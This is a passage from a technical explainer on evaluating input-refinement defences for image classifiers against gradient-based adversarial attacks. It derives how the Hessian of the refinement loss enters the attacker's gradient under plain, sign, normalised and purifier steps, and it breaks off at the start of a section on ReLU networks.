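# The Hessian in gradients through input refinement, and whether first-order attacks are enough to evaluate a defence

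## What is input refinement, and what must an attacker differentiate?

Input refinement defends an image classifier against deliberately corrupted inputs by altering each image with one or more gradient steps on some loss before the classifier labels it. Papers call variants of the idea purification, counterattacks or anti-adversaries. Researchers test such a defence by attacking it, usually with methods that follow gradients. Because the defence already contains a gradient, an attacker who differentiates through it must differentiate that gradient, which produces a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Researchers disagree about how much the Hessian matters.

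### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system err. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial image $x'$ as one that is close to an original image $x$ under some distance measure but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The two images look the same to a person, and the difference between them, $\delta = x' - x$, is called the perturbation.

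The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ sets how close the altered input must stay to the original. Much of the work on refinement defences measures perturbations in the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, where the size of $\delta$ is the size of its largest entry. The attacker may then change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The common budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each colour value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. Real attackers don't have to obey this limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the setting highly limited. They keep it because it is exact, and because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic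 conditions too.

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defence's algorithm. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where designers assume the enemy knows everything about the system except a replaceable key. If a defence draws fresh random numbers for each input, those numbers may stay secret, but the attacker knows their distribution.

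Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, evaluators would measure it under the worst perturbation the budget allows, but finding that perturbation exactly is usually intractable, so they run an attack and count its successes. An image counts as robust if the attack fails, even if a better attack would have succeeded. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Random trials are weaker still. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

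*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily the bound becomes loose. Croce and colleagues re-examined a defence that adds a layer to a classifier, where the layer solves a differential equation. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, to build perturbations against the original classifier, and the defended classifier kept 60.9% accuracy on them. But AutoAttack by default returns the clean image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of the test images were unperturbed. When they instead raised the loss on every image as far as they could, accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the original classifier's 53.9%.

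### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

We treat an image as a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers. For CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, $n = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$. A loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output fits a given label worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the label.

The gradient of a loss, $\nabla L(x)$, is the vector of its $n$ partial derivatives $\partial L/\partial x_i$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes with one colour value, and the vector points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

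The Jacobian of a vector-valued function $R$ is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with $\partial R_i/\partial x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$.

The Hessian of a loss $g$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 g/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. It gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as the input moves, which makes it the Jacobian of the gradient. Take $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$. Its gradient is $(2x_1x_2,\ x_1^2)$ and its Hessian is

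$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2x_2 & 2x_1 \\ 2x_1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point $(1, 3)$ the gradient is $(6, 1)$ and the first column of the Hessian is $(6, 2)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 should therefore change the gradient by about $(0.06, 0.02)$, and the gradient at $(1.01, 3)$ is indeed $(6.06, 1.0201)$. Where a loss is locally linear, the Hessian is zero and the gradient is constant. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full Hessian has about 9.4 million entries.

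### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present it as a method for the attacker's problem of maximising the loss inside the budget. With $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for the attack loss, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

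The attacker computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$ and keeps only the sign of each entry. Every colour value with a non-zero gradient then moves by exactly the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. This is the most effective small step in the maximum norm, because that norm limits each value separately, so moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value outside the allowed range to the nearest value that is within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. The method is called descent because raising the attack loss is the same as lowering its negative.

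Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times. A typical configuration has 20 steps of 4/255 within a budget of 8/255, so two steps can move a colour value from the middle of its allowed range to the edge, and the remaining steps correct earlier choices. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. It takes little compute, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a 2026 study of PGD, notes that it was found to underestimate worst-case vulnerability. APGD, a later version of PGD, adapts the step size as it runs.

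Randomised defences need one addition. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the input, a gradient from a single draw may point somewhere that the next draw does not support. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, replaces it with an average over draws. Athalye and colleagues justify this by exchanging the gradient and the expectation, which for the attack loss reads

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big].$$

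In practice, the attacker runs the defence several times at each step and averages the gradients. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one.

### Two defences that refine their inputs

A refinement defence has two parts. The static model $f$ is an ordinary trained classifier. The refinement $R$ changes the input by descending a refinement loss $g$, in the simplest case with one step of size $\eta$:

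$$R(x) = x - \eta\,\nabla g(x).$$

The full defence applies $f$ to the refined input, $F(x) = f(R(x))$. Designs differ mainly in their choice of $g$, since the true label is unavailable at test time.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, let the static model supply a label. Attacks work by lowering the classifier's confidence in the true class, and their "anti-adversary layer" pushes the other way. It first runs the static model on the incoming image and records the predicted label $\hat y$. It then starts from a zero correction $\gamma^0 = 0$ and repeats

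$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\gamma L(f(x+\gamma^k), \hat y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy. After $K$ steps the static model classifies $x + \gamma^K$. In most of their experiments Alfarra and colleagues set $K = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.15$. That step is about 38/255, nearly five times the attacker's whole budget of 8/255, and their algorithm has no projection to pull the image back. It also has no randomness, so averaging with EOT gains an attacker nothing.

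The layer adds little computation and needs no retraining. It barely changes accuracy on clean images because it raises confidence in the label the static model has already chosen. For the same reason, if an attacker has already pushed the image into a wrong class, the layer raises confidence in that class. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation that fools the static model also fools the full defence, but they consider an attacker with that much knowledge the least realistic case.

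Hedge Defense, from Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, avoids committing to one label by raising the loss of all of them at once. For an incoming image it

1. adds uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to each colour value;
2. computes the cross-entropy for each of the $C$ classes in turn, as if that class were the true one, and sums the results;
3. moves every colour value by 4/255 in the direction that raises the sum, and projects back to within 8/255 of the incoming image;
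4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken 20 steps, then passes the result to the static model.

Apart from the loss, this is PGD with the settings given above. Ascending a loss means descending its negative, so the refinement loss in the notation used here is $g(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} L(f(x), c)$.

Wu and colleagues rely on a property of adversarial training to make an attack on every class help the true one. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples that they generate during training, flattens the loss of the true class around each image and leaves the losses of the false classes steeper. The steeper losses dominate the gradient of the summed loss, so the refinement mostly lowers the probability of false classes, and the true class gains the probability they lose. The summed loss also equals, up to a constant, $C$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence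 from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output, so raising it moves the image towards a confident prediction.

Wu and colleagues work through the argument for an input that is a single number whose sign is its true class. Suppose the learned boundary sits at a small positive value $\zeta$ instead of zero, and every clean input lies further than $\epsilon$ from zero, where $\epsilon > \zeta$. The classifier then makes no errors on clean inputs. An attacker who can shift inputs by $\epsilon$ can move those between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon + \zeta$ into the gap between 0 and $\zeta$, where the classifier gets them wrong. If the false class has the steeper slope, the refinement shifts these inputs by $\epsilon$ back to where they came from. If the true class has the steeper slope, the refinement pushes them further in the attacker's direction.

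Wu and colleagues ran one direct test of whether the slopes favour the true class in a real network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, PGD turned 2,908 correctly classified images into errors. They then attacked those wrong predictions, and 1,928 of the images (66%) returned to the correct class. The same second attack overturned the predictions for only 2,551 (46%) of the 5,584 images that had withstood PGD. Wrong predictions were therefore less stable than correct ones. But the PGD attack targeted only the static model, and an attacker who expects refinement could look for more stable errors.

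*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) applies the same idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It runs PGD to push an image's internal representation as far as possible from where it started, and names Hedge Defense as the most closely related method. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) refines several views of each image in a similar way. Purification with a learned density instead moves the input towards images that are more probable under a generative model, which *FPT-Noise* (2025) summarises as maximising the sample's log-likelihood. Other test-time defences adapt model parameters instead of the input, as in the prompt tuning that *Beyond False Stability* (2026) examines.

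### Attacking the static model or the full defence

An evaluator can test a refinement defence in two ways. One is to attack the static model, following $\nabla_x L(f(x), y)$, and to hand the finished adversarial images to the full defence. The other is to attack the full defence itself, following

$$\nabla_x L(F(x), y) = \nabla_x L\big(f(R(x)), y\big).$$

An attack on the static model searches for images that $f$ misclassifies without refinement. The refinement then changes those images, perhaps enough to remove the error, and the attack does not account for this change. Wu and colleagues used this method for their main results. They argued that a defence should not interfere while the attacker is generating examples, since adding their refinement at that stage could greatly weaken the attack, and they reported attacks on the full defence separately. But a failed attack on the full defence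 gives only another upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues set a stricter rule, that a white-box attacker knows about the test-time optimisation and may use it. *ATAC* (2025), a test-time correction for CLIP, follows this rule in its evaluation by maximising the attack loss over the whole pipeline, with EOT.

Attacking the static model is still a useful check, and it is a natural first choice against the anti-adversary layer because the layer keeps the static model's label. But it cannot show that a defence withstands an attacker who accounts for the refinement. Such an attacker needs the gradient of $F$ or a workable substitute, such as the identity approximation, which treats the refinement as if it left the input unchanged. *CLIPure* (2025), which purifies CLIP's internal representation of an image, explains why the exact gradient is difficult to compute. Each purification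 step already contains a gradient, so differentiating through the steps requires higher-order derivatives.

Such an attacker is still a first-order adversary, because it uses only values and gradients of the attack loss. Second derivatives of the refinement loss appear in those gradients because the defence itself takes gradient steps. A curvature-using attack instead takes second derivatives of its own attack loss to choose its steps, and it can do so even against a classifier with no refinement. "Second-order" can refer to either case, and evidence about one does not settle the other. To run ordinary PGD against the full defence, an attacker needs the gradient of $F$.

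## Why does the gradient through a refinement step contain the Hessian?

A refinement step subtracts the gradient of a refinement loss from the incoming image. If the attacker changes the image slightly, the refined image changes because both its starting point and the subtracted gradient change. The Hessian of the refinement loss is the rate at which that gradient changes with the image, so it appears when the attacker differentiates the full defence.

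### One refinement step

Write $z = R(x) = x - \eta\nabla g(x)$ for the refined image and $\ell(z) = L(f(z), y)$ for the attack loss of the static model on it. Coordinate $i$ of the refined image is

$$z_i = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is $-\eta\,\partial^2 g/\partial x_i\partial x_j$, plus 1 if $i = j$. The Jacobian of the step is therefore $I - \eta H(x)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The chain rule multiplies the gradient of $\ell$ by the transpose of this Jacobian, and since $H$ is symmetric, the transpose is the same matrix:

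$$\nabla_x\,\ell(R(x)) = \big(I - \eta H(x)\big)\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

The Hessian $H(x)$ is evaluated at the incoming image $x$, but the loss gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ is evaluated at the refined image $z$, so the attacker has to run the refinement before computing the loss or its gradient. Dropping the Hessian-dependent term $-\eta H(x)\nabla\ell(z)$ leaves the identity approximation $\nabla\ell(z)$. The attacker then applies the gradient at the refined image to the incoming one.

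The earlier example $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ can check the formula. At $(1, 3)$ the gradient is $(6, 1)$, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to $(0.4, 2.9)$, and the Jacobian is

$$I - 0.1\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 should move the refined point by $(0.004, -0.002)$. Refining $(1.01, 3)$ directly gives $(0.404, 2.89799)$, which agrees. If the attack loss has gradient $(1, 3)$ at the refined point, the full gradient with respect to the input is $(-0.2, 2.8)$, while the identity approximation gives $(1, 3)$. PGD keeps only the signs, so it lowers $x_1$ with the full gradient and raises it with the identity approximation.

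*Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2021) derives the same Jacobian for a defence that refines one copy of the image towards each candidate label, classifies every copy with the static model, and normalises the resulting probabilities. Each copy contributes its own Hessian to the gradient.

A programmer can also introduce the identity approximation by accident. PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, returns a gradient as plain numbers, without a record of how they depended on the image, unless the programmer requests that record. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), a paper on purifying images with a generative model, points out that if the defence's code computes its gradient without this record, the attack treats the subtracted gradient as a constant and loses the Hessian-dependent term.

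### A two-class example

A linear classifier with two classes shows how much the term can change. Let $m = w\cdot x + b$ be the log-odds of the first class, which is the true one, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ be its probability. Suppose the squared length of the weight vector $w$ is 25 and $p = 0.6$, so that $m \approx 0.405$. The refinement descends the cross-entropy for the predicted class, as in the anti-adversary layer, but takes a plain gradient step instead of a sign step. Then $g(x) = -\log p$, with

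$$\nabla g = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad H = p(1-p)\,ww^\top.$$

The matrix $ww^\top$ sends every direction perpendicular to $w$ to zero and multiplies $w$ by its squared length. The curvature is therefore $0.24 \times 25 = 6$ along $w$ and zero in every direction perpendicular to it. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) derives the input Hessian of the cross-entropy for a deep network as the sum of two parts. One has the form above, with the network's Jacobian in place of $w$. The other comes from the curvature of the network's raw outputs, which is zero for a linear classifier.

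The attack gradient also lies along $w$, so the Jacobian acts on it as a single number, $1 - 6\eta$.

| Step size $\eta$ | Factor $1 - 6\eta$ | Log-odds after refinement | Effect of a small push towards the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.41 | The refined image moves 40% as far, in the same direction |
| 1/6 | 0 | 2.07 | No change to first order |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 3.41 | The refined image moves towards the true class |

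At $\eta = 0.1$ the identity approximation overstates the gradient but gets its direction right, so sign-based PGD takes the same step with either gradient. At $\eta = 0.3$ the approximation points in the wrong direction. Lowering the incoming log-odds from 0.405 to 0.305 makes the classifier less confident, so the refinement takes a longer step and the refined log-odds rise by about 0.08.

Following the exact gradient can produce a worse attack than following the identity approximation. At $\eta = 0.3$, an attacker who follows the exact gradient in small steps raises the incoming log-odds. The refined log-odds fall to a minimum of 2.86, when the incoming value is about 1.67, and the classifier is still correct there. The identity approximation lowers the incoming log-odds instead, which at first strengthens the correct answer. But once the incoming value drops below zero, the predicted label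 switches, the refinement starts to favour the wrong class, and the full defence fails. This requires moving the image by only about 0.08 in Euclidean distance. Neither gradient accounts for the switch, because the predicted label is constant on each side of it.

### Several steps

Most refinements repeat the step. Let $z_0 = x$ and $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\nabla g(z_k)$, and write $H_k$ for the Hessian at $z_k$. Each step has its own Jacobian, and the chain rule multiplies them:

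$$\nabla_x\,\ell(z_K) = (I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla\ell(z_K).$$

An attacker who unrolls the refinement evaluates this from right to left, starting with the attack gradient at the final image and passing it back through the last step, then through each earlier step in turn. The order matters because Hessians at different images generally don't commute.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive the same product for meta-learning, where a developer looks for initial network parameters from which a few training steps produce a good model for a new task. The initial parameters correspond to the incoming image, and the loss after training to the attack loss. One of the algorithms they analyse replaces the whole product with the identity.

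Multiplying out the brackets for two steps gives

$$(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1) = I - \eta(H_0+H_1) + \eta^2H_0H_1.$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product is close to the identity minus a sum. Nichol and colleagues use this expansion and warn that it holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small.

In the appendix to the Hedge Defense paper, Wu and colleagues write the Jacobian of their refinement as a sum of this kind, with 1 plus one second derivative for each step. The sign is plus because Hedge Defense ascends its loss. They leave out the step size, the sign operation and the projection. If each summand is the Hessian at that step's image, the formula agrees with the product only to first order in the step size. But just after the formula, they write the summands as derivatives with respect to both the step's image and the incoming image.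 Read that way, the sum is exact, although each summand then contains the factors of all the earlier steps. Wu and colleagues then drop the whole sum, arguing that it is tiny and takes a lot of computation.

The first-order sum can differ greatly from the product. If the factor is 0.4 at each of two steps, the product is 0.16, but the first-order sum is $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$, which has the wrong sign.

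For a single small step, the same expansion shows how much of the refinement's effect each attack takes into account. To first order in $\eta$, the loss of the full defence is $\ell(x) - \eta\,\nabla g(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$. With $H_\ell$ for the Hessian of the attack loss on the static model, its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell(x) \;-\; \eta\,H_\ell(x)\nabla g(x) \;-\; \eta\,H(x)\nabla\ell(x).$$

An attack on the static model uses only $\nabla\ell(x)$. The identity approximation also includes the middle term, because it evaluates the attack gradient at the refined image, but it omits the last term. When the refinement descends the same loss that the attacker raises, as the anti-adversary layer does when its predicted label is correct, the last two terms are equal, so the identity approximation captures half of the first-order effect. In the two-class example with $\eta = 0.01$, the derivative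 of the attack loss with respect to the log-odds is −0.400 for the static model, −0.376 with the identity approximation and −0.354 for the full defence. Nichol and colleagues find a similar factor of two between the full and simplified meta-learning gradients, averaged over tasks.

### Vanishing and exploding products

Over many steps, the factors compound. If the curvature stayed at 6 with $\eta = 0.1$, ten steps would multiply the gradient by $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001. With a curvature of −6, they would multiply it by $1.6^{10}$, or about 110. Even mild curvature has a large effect over 40 steps, which would multiply the gradient by about 0.015 at a curvature of 1 and by about 45 at a curvature of −1. The defences that Croce and colleagues examined used between 1 and 40 gradient steps, and they warn that gradients may vanish or explode when the number of iterations is large. They also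 say that the identity approximation can be weaker for long procedures. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) repeats the warning about vanishing and exploding gradients for attacks that differentiate through every step of a purification model.

In practice, the curvature changes between steps. In the two-class example, each step raises $p$, and $p(1-p)$ falls as $p$ approaches 1. Ten steps with $\eta = 0.1$ carry $p$ from 0.6 to 0.96, and the ten factors rise from 0.4 to 0.91. Their product is about 0.058, so the gradient is about 6% of the identity approximation. This is a much smaller reduction than the constant-curvature figure suggests. The first-order sum for the same ten steps is −1.28.

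The sign of the curvature depends partly on the design of the refinement. Descending the cross-entropy of a fixed label in a linear classifier gives positive curvature, so the refinement draws nearby images together. Hedge Defense ascends a sum of cross-entropies, so its refinement loss has negative curvature in the same classifier. At $p = 0.6$ the curvature along $w$ is −12, so a plain gradient step would push nearby images apart.

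A small gradient does not necessarily disturb PGD, since scaling every entry by the same positive number preserves the signs. Shrinking some directions more than others can disturb it. A direction with no curvature keeps its factor of 1, so after another direction has been multiplied by 0.4 ten times, the flat direction's relative weight has grown by a factor of nearly ten thousand, even if the attack loss depended on it very little to begin with. Very small entries can also round to zero. A vanishing gradient still correctly describes the defence near the current image, where small changes barely affect the result, but it does not show what a larger change would do.

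### Sign steps

Both refinement defences described earlier keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and this changes the derivative completely. The step is

$$z = x - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x)).$$

The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so a small change in the image usually leaves the subtracted vector unchanged. The Jacobian of a sign step is therefore the identity almost everywhere, with no Hessian term, and the identity approximation is exact there.

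The refined image still depends on the gradient, but it changes in jumps. When one entry of $\nabla g$ changes sign, the corresponding colour value of the refined image jumps by $2\eta$. With the anti-adversary layer's step of 0.15, the jump is 0.3, or about 76 of the 255 colour levels, while the attacker may change a value by at most eight levels. The Hessian determines how far the attacker must move the image to cause a jump. If the attacker moves the image by a small vector $d$, the gradient changes by about $H(x)d$, and an entry changes sign when its change is opposite in sign to its current value and larger in magnitude.

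Hedge Defense also projects its result back to within 8/255 of the incoming image. These limits move with the image, so if a value ends at the upper limit $x_i + \epsilon$, raising $x_i$ slightly raises the result by the same amount, and the derivative is still 1. If the initial noise is fixed and we ignore the limits of the pixel range, the Jacobian of the whole refinement is the identity almost everywhere, however many steps it takes. The formula that Wu and colleagues reach by dropping the second derivatives is therefore the actual derivative of their algorithm, though not for the reason they give. The Hessian appears in their derivation because they first leave out the sign operation, which they say does not affect their conclusion.

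Averaging gradients over the noise misses the effect of jumps. For example, if $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the average of $\mathrm{sign}(x+u)$ over $u$ is $x$ for any $x$ between −1 and 1, so the average has slope 1. But each draw has slope 0 almost everywhere, so the average of the slopes is 0. EOT uses the average of the gradients as the gradient of the average, which is valid for a smooth refinement but can fail for one that jumps. An attacker who averages gradients over the random start of Hedge Defense can therefore miss part of how the defence's average output responds to the image.

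An attacker who wants a more informative backward pass has to replace the sign function with something else. *Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness* considers three choices:

- Treat the whole refinement as the identity. The paper's adaptive attack does this.
- Substitute a smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1 and is steep only near zero. The Jacobian becomes $I - \eta DH$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the tangent at each gradient entry. The paper rejects this because its inputs to the function vary widely in size, and the slope is almost zero for the large ones.
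- Keep the sign in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass. This brings back the Hessian of the plain gradient step.

The last two give directions different from the literal derivative, which may be better or worse guides to the jumps. They also need care with units, because a sign step of 4/255 always moves a colour value by 4/255, while a plain step with the same $\eta$ moves it in proportion to the gradient. Ignoring the sign therefore puts a Hessian with an arbitrary scale into the backward pass.

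### Normalised and clipped steps

Some refinements divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The defences that Croce and colleagues tested include one that takes a single step of this kind. With $v = \nabla g(x)$ and $n = v/\|v\|$, the step is $z = x - \eta n$, and its Jacobian is

$$I - \frac{\eta}{\|v\|}\,(I - nn^\top)H(x).$$

The matrix $I - nn^\top$ removes the part of a vector that lies along the gradient. It appears because changing the gradient's length does not change its direction, so only changes perpendicular to it matter. In the two-class example, the gradient always lies along $w$, so only its length can change. The projection therefore removes the entire Hessian and leaves the identity at every step size, including the one where a plain step would reverse the attack direction.

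In other cases, normalising can make the Hessian term larger. The factor $\eta/\|v\|$ grows as the refinement loss flattens, and near a minimum a tiny change in the image can greatly change the gradient's direction. The order of the matrices also matters, because the Jacobian is no longer symmetric. The attacker needs to multiply the attack gradient by the Jacobian's transpose, $I - (\eta/\|v\|)\,H(x)(I - nn^\top)$.

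Wesego and Rooshenas give a general form that covers these cases. If the update is $U(x, v)$, a function of the image and its gradient, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial v}\,H(x).$$

The matrix $\partial U/\partial v$ is $-\eta I$ for a plain step, zero almost everywhere for a sign step, and $-(\eta/\|v\|)(I - nn^\top)$ for a normalised step. With momentum, the update also depends on earlier gradients, so the chain rule needs further terms for their dependence on the image.

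Many programs also clip the refined image to the valid pixel range, from 0 to 1. These limits stay fixed, unlike the limits around the incoming image. A value that the refinement pushes below 0 stays at 0 when the attacker changes it slightly, so its derivative is 0. Clipping after a plain step gives the attack gradient

$$(I - \eta H(x))\,C\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $C$ is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each clipped value and 1 for the others. The attacker can still learn something about a clipped pixel, because the Hessian connects it to the other pixels. After a sign step there is no Hessian in the derivative, so the entry for that pixel is exactly zero.

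### Purifiers that output the gradient directly

The Hessian is harder to notice when a network outputs the refinement gradient directly. In purification with a learned density, the refinement loss is the negative log-density, $g(x) = -\log p(x)$. The gradient of the log-density is called the score.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, study two versions of this idea. In an energy-based model, a network assigns each image a single number $U(x)$, the energy, which is lower for more probable images. The purifier repeats a Langevin step, a gradient step with added random noise:

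$$x^{k+1} = x^k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^k) + \eta\,\xi_k.$$

The noise $\xi_k$ does not depend on the image, so its derivative is zero and the Jacobian of the step is $I - (\eta^2/2)\nabla^2U(x^k)$. The Hessian appears because the purifier's step uses the gradient of $U$, and the attacker differentiates that step.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In one common form, the network outputs an estimate $s(x)$ of the score, and a simplified refinement step is $z = x + \eta\,s(x)$. The attacker differentiates the network once and obtains the Jacobian $I + \eta J_s$, where $J_s$ is the Jacobian of $s$. No second derivative appears in the code, but if $s$ is exactly the score, then $J_s$ is the Hessian of the log-density, and the step has the same Jacobian $I - \eta H$ as before. A trained network only approximates the score, so $J_s$ need not be symmetric, and the attacker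 must use the transpose of $J_s$.

The same holds for a network that outputs a cleaned image. Wesego and Rooshenas use Tweedie's formula, which relates an ideal denoiser $D$ to the score of images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$D(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x).$$

Differentiating both sides shows that the denoiser's Jacobian is the identity plus $\sigma^2$ times the Hessian of the noised log-density. An attack that differentiates through a denoiser therefore uses this Hessian implicitly. Du and colleagues apply the chain rule to energy-based and diffusion purifiers in the same way. They hold the recorded noise fixed and multiply the Jacobians of the steps from the last to the first.

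An attacker can still lose the term here by treating a network's output as constant. The purifier in *TARO* builds a target image $T(x)$ from several denoised versions of the input and descends the squared distance to that target. It holds the target fixed while it computes this gradient. With a plain step of size $\eta$, the refined image is

$$z = x - 2\eta\,(x - T(x)) = (1-2\eta)\,x + 2\eta\,T(x),$$

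and its Jacobian is $(1-2\eta)I + 2\eta J_T$, where $J_T$ is the Jacobian of the target. An attacker who also holds the target fixed keeps only $(1-2\eta)I$. At $\eta = 1/2$ this is zero, although the refined image is then the target itself and may respond strongly to the input.

### Defences that adapt parameters

A defence can also take its gradient step on the network's parameters. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such method, called dent (defensive entropy minimisation). At test time, dent adjusts the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalisation layers, and the amount of smoothing applied to the input, to make the predictions more confident.

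Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters that adapt, and consider one plain step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta g(x, \theta)$. The static model then classifies $x$ with parameters $\theta'$. The image now affects the attack loss directly and through the adapted parameters, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_x\ell(x, \theta') \;-\; \eta\,M^\top\,\nabla_{\theta}\ell(x, \theta'), \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

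The matrix $M$ holds mixed second derivatives, with one row per adapted parameter and one column per colour value, so it is usually not square. It gives the rate at which the parameter update changes with the image. Treating the adapted parameters as constants drops the second term, just as the identity approximation drops the Hessian-dependent term for input refinement.

Wang and colleagues argue that a defence which updates after every attack step has the advantage of moving last, because the attacker must use a gradient from the previous parameters. This holds for an attacker who treats the parameters as fixed, but one who differentiates through the update accounts for how the parameters will respond to a small change in the image. The two attacks that Wang and colleagues designed specifically against dent do not take this derivative. One targets the network without its updates, and the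 other mixes adversarial and natural images in the same batch. The gradient is more complicated when the images in a batch share one set of adapted parameters, because changing one image can alter the predictions for the others.

### Two meanings of "second-order"

*Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness* omits the Hessian partly because it is hard to compute and partly because robustness tests usually consider only first-order adversaries. The second reason depends on confusing the two uses of second derivatives distinguished earlier. The gradient of the full defence is $(I - \eta H(x))\nabla\ell(z)$, and removing $H$ gives a different vector.

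An attacker could estimate the same gradient without computing any derivatives. If the refinement of a CIFAR-10 image is smooth, the attacker can run the full defence once on the original image and once more for each of its 3,072 colour values, changing that value alone by a tiny amount. Dividing each change in the loss by the change in the input closely approximates the full gradient, including the effect of the Hessian. In the two-class example, two loss values are enough to show that the attack direction reverses at $\eta = 0.3$.

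Attacks that use curvature instead use the Hessian to choose the attack step. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) builds a perturbation from $H_\ell^{-1}\nabla\ell$, where $H_\ell$ is the Hessian of the attack loss itself. The inverse adjusts the step's direction according to how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. The method avoids forming the Hessian by comparing gradients at two nearby images and approximating the inverse over several iterations. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) also uses the input Hessian to adjust the gradient before taking a step.

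The two uses can be combined, and the result shows why they are different. For an input that is a single number, the first derivative of the full defence's loss is $(1 - \eta g''(x))\,\ell'(z)$. Differentiating again gives

$$\big(1 - \eta g''(x)\big)^2\,\ell''(z) \;-\; \eta\,g'''(x)\,\ell'(z).$$

Even with a single refinement step, an attack that uses curvature therefore involves third derivatives of the refinement loss, whereas ordinary PGD needs only second derivatives.

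## How large is the Hessian term in a deep network?

For a plain refinement step, the Hessian-dependent term in the attacker's gradient is $-\eta H(x)\nabla\ell(z)$. This term is negligible only if it is small compared with $\nabla\ell(z)$. Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, u)$ for an input $u$. For these classifiers, the Hessian of the cross-entropy has a short exact formula, but the formula misses part of the network's curvature.

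### The formula for ReLU networks

A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits $s_1, \dots, s_C$, and converts them to probabilities $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, every layer before the probabilities is linear, so *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) writes the logits near a given image as a linear function of the input. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, with one row per class and one column per colour value.

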